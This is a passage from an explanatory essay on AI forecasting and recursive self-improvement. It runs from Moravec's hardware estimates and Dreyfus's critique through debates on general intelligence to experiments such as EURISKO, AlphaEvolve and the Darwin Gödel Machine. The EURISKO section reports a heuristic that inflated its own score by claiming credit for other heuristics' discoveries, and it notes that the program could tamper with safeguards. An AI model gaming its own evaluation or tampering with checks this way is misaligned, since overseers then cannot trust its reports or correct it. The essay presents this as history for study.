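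### Computers with the power of an insect

Moravec mainly blamed hardware. He based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written vision programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

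By contrast, AI researchers had about 1 MIPS. Computing power per dollar rose enormously between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec says that AI laboratories used the improvement to buy cheaper machines and more of them, so a typical program still ran at 1 MIPS in 1990. He rated a robot with 100 MIPS as roughly equal to a housefly. Some researchers did not see that they had too little computing power. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704, which ran at less than 1 MIPS, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory.

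The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a good objection to Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they obviously needed a lot of computation, and had chosen problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, where faster computers would not necessarily help. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. He thought the unconscious remainder needed huge amounts of both computing power and knowledge, but he still saw computing power as the main limit on the pace of progress.

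Moravec's figure for the brain is very uncertain. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, proposed comparing numbers of neurons instead of volumes. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but his own numbers give only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which implies that it is too large. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the connections between groups of brain cells, was 10 billion MIPS. Even the lowest of these figures is a million times the computing power that AI programs had for thirty years. A very efficient program might need less computing power than a brain, and Armstrong and colleagues note that the Dartmouth group was implicitly betting on this, which wasn't foolish in 1955, though nobody had evidence for it.

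### What Dreyfus saw in 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus identified many of these obstacles early. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs left out three things that people do when they think. People have a "fringe consciousness", a vague background awareness that can, for example, draw a chess player's attention to one part of the board without checking every piece. They can tell the essential parts of a situation from the accidental ones. They also tolerate ambiguity, so a word with several meanings rarely confuses them. He also noticed a cycle in AI research, in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

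AI researchers mostly ignored or mocked Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) made fun of an article Dreyfus wrote after his 1965 report. By Papert's account, Dreyfus argued in it that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the 1965 report, which he found largely correct about the AI methods of its time, and for roughly the right reasons.

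Armstrong and colleagues also find Dreyfus's report remarkably prescient, but they think he went too far by treating the obstacles as limits on digital computers. He wrote that nothing could be done "directly" towards building intelligent machines and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital ones. Muehlhauser reads him more generously and thinks he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the hand-written symbolic programs of the 1960s. The report's abstract supports the harsher reading, because in it Dreyfus says that significant progress in two of his four areas of intelligent activity must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

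The stronger claim turned out to be wrong. In *Alchemy and AI*, Michael Wollowski (2024) revisited game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition, the four fields in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation. He judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all but problem solving. His verdict on translation is debatable, but these networks run on digital computers. The weaker claim, that hand-written symbolic programs would not be enough, has held up well.

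### Learning from data

Learning programs, an alternative to hand-written ones, had existed since the 1950s. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe early AI as having one school that used logic and another, which included the perceptron, that used statistics. A learning program needs many examples of the letter A, rather than a description of it, and enough computing power to adjust itself to them. For decades, researchers had too few examples and too little computing power.

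In 1973 Lighthill reported that it seemed feasible for speech recognition programs to learn to handle more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could handle several thousand words from any English speaker. It had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Moravec saw similar progress in programs that read printed text. On computers of about 10 MIPS, they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best of them learned everything from examples.

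In the 2010s researchers extended this approach to much larger neural networks. In *Rule of the Robots* (2021), Martin Ford attributes most of that decade's progress to bigger networks, faster hardware and more training data. Learning also weakened the other obstacles. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned to evaluate board positions, so it did not need the human formula that Lighthill had regarded as the real intelligence in a chess program. Language models learn from text much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat's staff had to type in. This partly settles the dispute between Hanson and Moravec, since a program that can learn from data can use computing power to gain knowledge.

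Programs that learned were still brittle. Ford describes a test of DQN, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play Atari video games at a superhuman level. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When researchers at the robotics company Vicarious shifted the paddle a few pixels higher, the program's performance collapsed, and it had to be retrained from scratch. Ford concluded that fundamental innovations were needed and that progress from scale alone was beginning to run out. The second conclusion, at least, was premature, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment was still growing fast in 2026.

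### Was human-level AI remote, or were the methods wrong?

The early failures are strong evidence that hand-written rules, on computers with perhaps a millionth of the brain's power or less, could not produce general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about systems that learn from data on far more powerful computers. If someone argues that human-level AI is still remote because Simon and Minsky were wrong, they have to name an obstacle that made those predictions fail and still exists. The best candidate is machines' lack of adaptability. DQN learned Breakout without hand-written rules, but it could not adapt to a change that a human player might not have noticed.

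A sceptic can fairly reply that the next obstacle may be one that nobody has identified. The Dartmouth group was expert and reasonably careful, but it still misjudged the problem by decades. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind", where hard work and money reliably bring a goal closer, and "insight", which requires a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, and the steady improvement of computer chips is their prime example. Insight is much harder to forecast, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to solve since the nineteenth century. Reading printed text took a good deal of grind, but decades of grind on Cyc did not produce common sense. Trends in hardware and spending are a reasonable guide to when adaptability will arrive if it needs only more computing power, but they can't supply 2045 or any other date if it needs a new idea.

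Lighthill reported the common view that highly general learning systems were not a realistic prospect for the twentieth century, which proved correct. He declined to speculate about anything later because it was too uncertain. McCarthy thought researchers would keep inventing general schemes for intelligence and that one would most likely prove adequate eventually, though he wished the inventors would express their hopes more cautiously.

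## Why might self-improvement need a general, adaptable machine?

Machines' lack of adaptability counts against a singularity only if self-improvement depends on adaptability. The case that it does runs as follows:

1. AI cannot keep improving for long through tuning alone. It also needs new ideas.
2. Finding new ideas takes many unlike skills, such as mathematics, programming, designing experiments and judging which results matter.
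3. A narrow program cannot carry its skill from one kind of task to another.
4. Therefore narrow programs cannot sustain a loop of self-improvement, and only general adaptive AI could.

By definition, a narrow program cannot transfer its skills, so that claim needs no testing. The claims about ideas and skills concern how research works, and they could be false. Even if all the premises are true, they only rule out a single narrow program sustaining the loop. A large collection of narrow programs might still sustain it. The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that one machine must have all the skills, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

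### Good's argument uses only one skill

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Only one of those activities, designing machines, drives his intelligence explosion. A machine that was better than anyone at designing machines would drive it just as well, even if it couldn't write poetry or cross-examine witnesses.

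Good therefore gave a sufficient condition for an explosion, not a necessary one. Even if a machine that can do everything would set off an explosion, a less general machine might too.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes explicit that Good's design step has to repeat, which requires each machine to be better than the last at designing machines. If the first machine designs a second that is better only at chess, the process stops there.

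The self-improvement loop requires skill at designing AI, but people disagree about how much else that skill involves. I. J. Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, which suggests he saw it as more than a narrow engineering problem.

### Seed AI and the changing coin

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he accepted a description of it as an AI with general problem-solving abilities slightly above the human level that starts designing better AIs. By then he preferred to ask more broadly how the power of any thinking system grows with more resources and further improvement. He noted that Go programs had recently improved very fast without anything he would call a seed AI, so he didn't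 think rapid progress in one field required a general machine.

He did think that some ways of learning are more general than others, and he used coin tosses to show it. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. Someone who knows this can write a program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, and no other program will do better on that coin over the long run. A more general program could use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This program starts at 1/2, and after 73 heads in 100 tosses it gives 74/102, or about 0.725. Because it isn't written for a particular coin, it makes some poor predictions at the start.

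If someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed program will keep predicting 0.73. A program that starts over with Laplace's rule will predict about 0.08 after seven heads in 100 tosses. But if the tosses go heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, whereas a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss correctly. Yudkowsky saw no sharp boundary between Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero and a human being. He thought each could learn a wider class of problems than the one before.

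There is good reason to think that self-improvement needs adaptability. Each new AI model has faults that the previous one didn't have, so a program with a fixed method for correcting the old faults may be useless against the new ones.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the idea of adaptability more exact by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. His measure takes into account what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this definition, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

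Nobody is born knowing chess, so we assume that a human champion must have been good at learning, and is therefore intelligent. But a chess program may have reached the same level in a very different way. In that case Chollet, like Lighthill, credits the intelligence to the people who created the program.

If he is right, a narrow program can't do the researchers' job, no matter how good it is at its own. The researchers can write a program for a task that nobody has automated before, which a chess program can't do.

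Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to a system from those that are also new to its developers. A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs can classify photographs it hasn't seen, but its developers knew what sort of picture to expect. A household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have to deal with things its developers never foresaw. Research is more like the robot's case, because its problems are new to everyone involved. Chollet wrote in 2019 that arguably no AI system could yet handle even one broad field of this kind, such as driving or housework.

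His account supports the need for adaptability much better than breadth, because new ideas in AI are likely to require skills that nobody has built into the machine.

### Big ideas, small ideas and tuning

Tuning means finding the best settings for a design that someone else has made. A program that can choose only from a fixed list of designs must stop improving once it has found the best one, but the list may be very long. Twenty design choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ combinations. A program that tested a million of them every second would need about three million years to try them all, so it could keep finding improvements for a long time, though they would probably get smaller.

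Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's emphasis on hardware, debated the pace of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might allow one machine to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations and a large body of accumulated knowledge, spread across many teams that would copy and trade with one another. In his view, no single machine would need all the skills that drive progress.

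Some later evidence supports Hanson's view. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly gains from better algorithms, partly from the computation needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012. They attribute these gains largely to many incremental changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

This evidence measures how few resources researchers need to match an existing performance, so it does not count ideas that make something possible for the first time. The incremental changes were also ideas, though small ones, and a person usually had to see that each was worth trying. The evidence is therefore consistent with the premise that progress needs new ideas, but most of those ideas may not require genius.

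### Research by many specialised services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the most detailed alternative to a single general machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, none of which requires competence at everything, and that a different AI service could perform each one. These tasks include developing training algorithms, designing benchmarks (standard tests of performance), searching for better network designs, and designing chips. He called the full range of such services "comprehensive AI services", and he included the service of developing new services.

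Suppose a company wants a better translation system. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, another suggests designs, and others build and test the system. A monitoring service then gathers data from all the copies in use, and a development service uses that data to produce an upgrade. The translation system never rewrites itself, and it may not learn anything while working.

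This arrangement separates learning from competence, as AI developers already do when they release a model with fixed weights. In people the two normally go together, but Drexler observes that we would still consider a brilliant scientist intelligent if a drug stopped him from forming new long-term memories.

A system made of unadaptable parts could therefore be adaptable as a whole. The box of ten thousand narrow programs could not perform a new task until an engineer added another program, but Drexler's system would include an automated engineer to do this.

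Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which a service that develops new services would provide. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". He therefore doesn't claim that self-improvement can do without general AI, but he rejects the need to put the ability to develop new capabilities inside one machine that acts on its own and modifies itself.

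Drexler also argues that automation will eventually cover all of AI research. He reasons that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, and that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks. The logic is valid, but a sceptic would doubt the first premise. Drexler conceded that people still had to define the range of designs for an automated search to explore, and he expected that work, along with fundamental innovations, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas, but in 2019 AI research still needed human engineers.

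His claim that the tasks are only loosely connected is also questionable. When an experiment gives a surprising result, the cause may be a bug in the code, a badly designed benchmark or a real discovery, and telling which requires some knowledge of all three. Human laboratories divide this work successfully, but their members can follow a colleague's explanation and learn enough of the colleague's field to help. Their success therefore doesn't show that a team of truly narrow members could do the same.

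### Adaptable specialists

The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that researchers should give up general intelligence as a goal. They argue that even humans aren't general, because people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and have trouble noticing the rest. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write.

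They also argue that specialists will outperform generalists because every system has limited resources. If two tasks compete for the same capacity in a network, training on one can damage performance on the other. They expect a machine that does both protein folding and laundry to be worse at each job than a machine that does only that job, unless it is made of specialised parts.

They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence. This is AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns.

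Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Chollet had used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's coin example is one answer to this argument. Most conceivable sequences of tosses have no pattern, and no method can predict those. But in the real world, a coin that has landed heads a million times will probably land heads again, and a learner that looks for patterns does very well. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but AI research doesn't require such a machine.

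The argument about limited capacity is stronger, but how much it matters depends on which tasks one machine has to combine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Writing code, reading technical papers and interpreting experiments probably have much more in common than folding proteins and folding laundry do.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't discuss self-improvement, but AI research is a task that people can do, so a machine that met their definition could learn to do it better than the best human researchers. Good's argument would then apply. Goldfeder and colleagues give up breadth in the finished specialist but keep an extremely general ability to learn, much as Drexler keeps it in the process that develops new services. Neither proposal shows that self-improvement is possible without adaptability.

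### All human work or only AI research?

"General" can mean able to do all human work or able to do all the work of AI research. A machine that improves AI software has to be good at mathematics, programming and experiments, and at judging which ideas deserve scarce computing time. It doesn't have to comfort a patient, persuade a jury or mend a pipe. It would be far broader than AlphaGo but fall far short of Good's definition. If it also had to improve chip manufacturing, it would need more skills, including some for dealing with factories.

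A self-improving machine might still need wide knowledge, though knowing about many fields is easier than being able to work in all of them. Drexler points out that translation is a single task but benefits from knowing some history, chemistry and psychology. Similarly, an AI improving a chatbot's medical advice would have to recognise bad advice, though it could use existing tests or ask doctors.

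A self-improving machine would certainly need to be adaptable within AI research, because the field keeps changing. A program that had mastered the methods of 2012 but couldn't learn new ones would have been little use a few years later. So the strongest version of the sceptic's premise is that runaway self-improvement needs a system, perhaps made of many parts, that can keep learning to do whatever AI research requires.

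This version makes it harder to infer much about 2045 from the jobs that machines can't do. AI might automate its own research while people still did most of the plumbing and nursing, and the improved AI might then learn those jobs too. In that case, general ability across all human work would be a result of self-improvement instead of a condition for it. Drexler similarly describes general-purpose agents as possible products of AI development, not components of it.

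Self-improvement may not require full automation of AI research either. In one of Ord's examples of partial automation, AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Such help can speed up research without causing runaway progress, and estimating how much automation would cause it requires growth models.

### Would a general machine be enough?

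In 2017, two years before he published his definition of intelligence, Chollet argued in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that even an AI with general abilities above the human level would not set off an intelligence explosion. If he was right, the singularity is doubtful even if general adaptive AI arrives well before 2045.

Chollet's main claim was that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes tools, books, institutions and other people. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not usually have exceptional power over the world, and concluded that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI alone, nor could an AI build a better AI alone. Civilisation as a whole does that work, and it has improved its own tools for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. He also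 argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as it did from 1950 to 2000.

Drexler agreed that improvement takes place across a whole system, but he thought the pace could increase with "no obvious limits" as AI took over more of the research. He cited Chollet's essay as an example of scepticism based on the assumption that an explosion needs a self-improving agent. The involvement of many people and tools therefore doesn't settle how fast progress can go.

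Yudkowsky's reply to the point about IQ is convincing. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about what a machine with those advantages could do. The difference between humans and chimpanzees, which don't build rockets, is a better guide to what a large gap in intelligence can produce.

The two sides are closer on bottlenecks than they seem. MIRI asks readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to use smaller experiments that finished sooner. So he accepted that bottlenecks could remove 95% of the gain, but the researchers would still make fifty years of progress in one year.

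He also pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that feedback loops can overcome bottlenecks. That comparison gives his argument limited support. Ord describes an economic theory in which new ideas become harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing exponentially, and growth has continued because the population grew too. Chollet could take that as support for his view. But better AI could add to the supply of researchers much faster than population growth does. His essay does not prove that this would fail to make up for harder problems, so "impossibility" was too strong a word.

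Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't surpass human methods of reasoning and science in a similar way. One possible reason is that progress is harder to check in AI research than in Go. Every game of Go has a clear winner, so the program could check its progress millions of times in software. An AI researcher may have to train a large model for weeks to test an idea, and the result may still be ambiguous.

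## What happened when narrow programs were set to improve themselves?

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs designed to improve themselves, so there is some evidence on whether narrow programs can keep improving. Interpreting that evidence requires distinguishing getting better at a task from getting better at improving.

Suppose a coding program solves 20% of a set of problems, and in each round it learns to solve a tenth of those it still fails. Its score rises to 28%, then 35.2%, then 41.7%, with smaller gains each round. Now suppose each round also makes the program better at improving itself, so that the fraction of failed problems it learns to solve rises from 10% to 12% to 14.4%. Its score then rises to 28%, 36.6% and 45.8%, and the gains grow from 8 points to 8.6 to 9.1. They must shrink eventually, because no score can pass 100%. Only the second program improves itself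 recursively. To tell which kind of program an experiment involved, we need to know what the program could change, what its makers kept fixed, and what determined whether a change was good.

### AM, a program that invented mathematics

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, presented a program called AM that explored elementary mathematics. Lenat wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that it began with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they were. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar ideas, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the theorem that every whole number factorises uniquely into primes.

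*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM reached the prime numbers. One heuristic was to name the overlap between two concepts when some examples of one, but not all, were also examples of the other. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, defined the set of such factorisations, and looked at which numbers produced them. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes, which led AM to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

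AM could add concepts but could not change its heuristics, and after a while it made few new discoveries. Lenat first blamed the fixed heuristics, which suited set theory but not the new fields that AM had opened. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) later explained that AM had been exploring the space of small programs in the language Lisp, and that its success now looked "more like a fluke". AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. To generalise "set of sets", AM replaced the word "Set" in the test with "List", and the result happened to be a sensible new concept. Small edits to short Lisp programs often produce good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related. But as AM built concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind edits to code that long seldom produce anything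 meaningful.

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded from this that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover. They also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resided, which is a fair question because Lenat, not AM, identified a class of lists as numbers.

Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and its successor at MIT, found another fault. To get from lists to numbers, AM used a heuristic that replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that any list of three things became T, T, T. The heuristic worked only once, because it could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists and its output had no structure left for it to work on. Haase concluded that a discovery program gets stuck unless it can use its own outputs as inputs, and the same condition applies to any self-improving machine.

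Such follow-up work was rare. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. This is easier to check now, because *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the original code has turned up in public archives.

### EURISKO, which could rewrite its own rules

Lenat designed EURISKO to invent heuristics as well as concepts. At first the results were terrible, because some heuristics contained more than a page of code and nearly every edit broke them. Over six years he split them into small labelled pieces, cutting the average piece from 60 lines to three. The edits then began to work. EURISKO could also create new kinds of label.

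Eurisko did get slightly better at improving itself. In one case it loosened a heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or", found that the new version was useless, and wrote itself a rule against that sort of change. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. But Lenat admitted that none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, which is what AM had lacked.

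EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could include up to 100 designs, so nobody could search all the possibilities. EURISKO started from a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, altered it, ran simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. This fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet.

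Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and carried 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few built-in assumptions about what a fleet should look like. Being narrow was an advantage in a field that people had barely explored.

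The journalist George Johnson introduced the program to general readers in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), but the title overstates the program's independence. Lenat had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. Every morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He took 60% of the credit for the victory, gave Eurisko 40%, and said that neither of them could have won alone.

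EURISKO did much worse when it worked on itself. One of its heuristics quickly rose to nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO could have tampered with any safeguard he wrote in a similar way, so he had to protect a small part of the code from changes. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but luckily it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but in his words this "always resulted in bugs".

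### AlphaZero and the search for better networks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind gave it only the rules of each game. Its neural network picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used this information to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had picked. After each batch of games against itself, the program adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the games' results. The improved network made the search better, which produced better examples for training the network.

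This is a real feedback loop, and within a day it took AlphaZero from random moves to superhuman play in all three games. As AlphaZero improved, it got better opponents and better examples to learn from, but it didn't change its network's design, its search procedure or the rule for adjusting its weights, all of which DeepMind's researchers had chosen. The researchers trained a fresh network for each game, so nothing it had learned about chess helped it learn Go. Its playing strength rose quickly early in training and then levelled off.

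Neural architecture search is closer to AI research, since it automates the design of networks. In an early and influential version, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one network to propose designs for others. Their system trained each proposed network to classify small images, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the first network to favour designs like the more accurate ones. After 12,800 designs, the best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human design.

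The proposer could only combine parts from a list that people had written. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared leading search methods with random choice from the same sort of list, using a common shortcut that lets many designs share one set of trained weights. Random choice did about as well, which suggests that much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the list.

The search also failed Haase's test, because it produced a better image classifier, which can't design networks and so couldn't be fed back into the search. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use architecture search as their example of "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and so runs into diminishing returns. They call self-improvement "strong" only when a system improves its own ability to improve.

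### AlphaEvolve and Google's training costs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines this kind of search with language models. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Language models suggest edits, the system runs and scores each edited version, and the better ones become starting points for more edits. The models can write any code rather than choosing from a fixed set of changes. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods of matrix multiplication and improvements to production chip circuits among its results.

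By DeepMind's own figures, AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the code for training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve's suggestions came from Gemini models, so the system helped slightly to produce its own successors.

A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is weak feedback. If every round of improvement cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Later rounds might save more if faster training led to models that were better at finding savings, but the 1% figure isn't evidence of that. AlphaEvolve also depends on having a score that a computer can calculate on its own. Timing a piece of code takes moments, unlike testing a new training method. People still had to decide which problems to give the system.

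### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

The system started with a simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent read the logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, it went into the archive with its test score. The archive kept even mediocre agents, because a change that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later. On one test,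 two of the final winner's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a problem so that another model could pick the best one.

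To test how much of this came from improvement in the ability to improve, Zhang and colleagues ran the system again with the original agent making all the modifications. Progress was good in the early rounds and then tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, which is the most direct evidence from any of these experiments that self-improvement can lead to further self-improvement, although it doesn't show that improvement sped up. They don't know whether the gains would have continued in a longer run. One run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks and was expensive.

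The gains were real but probably somewhat smaller than the best figures. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the run, a gain of 24 points, but the gain on the full test was only 16.5 points. The highest scorer among many candidates on a small test tends to be a lucky one. The changes did carry over to new conditions, however. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

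The language model stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing agents from the archive. The system could therefore find better ways to use the model's intelligence but could not increase it, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's abilities limit the system. This dependence on the model is also why neither this system nor AlphaEvolve provides much evidence about purely narrow programs. Both had a narrow job, but unlike EURISKO, they used language models that had learned from an enormous range of text and could already read an error log, suggest a cause and write a repair.

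Several later systems change parts of the design that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share what they have learned. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents goes further because it can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it has improved in more than one field. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This could keep the tests from becoming too easy for the agents, but it also brings back the danger Lenat met when a heuristic raised its own score.

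The table puts the six main experiments side by side.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | What judged success | Gain | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM (1976) | Its concepts | Its heuristics | Heuristics for interest, and Lenat | Hundreds of known concepts | When definitions grew long |
| EURISKO (1976–1983) | Concepts, heuristics, labels, control code | A small protected core | Simulations, its own scores, and Lenat | Two tournament wins; 11 useful heuristics in mathematics | In well-explored fields; edits to its control code failed |
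| AlphaZero (2017) | Its network's weights | Network design, search, learning rule | The rules of the game | Random to superhuman play | Far above human level, within each game |
| Architecture search (Zoph and Le) | The design of another network | Menu of parts, training method | Accuracy on images | 0.09 points over a human design | Limited to the menu |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Any code it was given | The scoring program, chosen by people | Automatic scores | 1% off Gemini's training time | Not reported; needs an automatic score |
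| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's tools and workflow | Language model, archive rules | Coding tests | 20% to 50%; 14.2% to 30.7% | Unknown beyond 80 rounds |

### Does lasting improvement need self-knowledge?

Jiang Zhang and colleagues propose a general reason why self-improvement levels off. They observe that language models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse without outside feedback on whether their answers are right. Models trained on the output of earlier models also tend to lose variety, a problem called model collapse.

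They compare this to John von Neumann's idea from the late 1940s that a machine must reach some level of complexity before it can build machines at least as complex as itself. Below that level, it can build only simpler ones. He tied this threshold to self-reproduction, which he thought required both a working machine and a description of it.

This sentence shows how the two parts fit together: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Following it reproduces the sentence. The part outside the quotation marks is the instruction to carry out, and the quoted part describes that instruction. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the mathematics of computation, implies that a program in any general-purpose programming language can obtain its own complete code in a similar way and then do anything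 computable with it.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, examines the result and chooses what to modify. They call this introspection and suggest that only systems with it can sustain fully autonomous self-improvement. They say today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because a model cannot inspect all of its own weights. They also prove that no general procedure can decide for every possible change whether it is an improvement.

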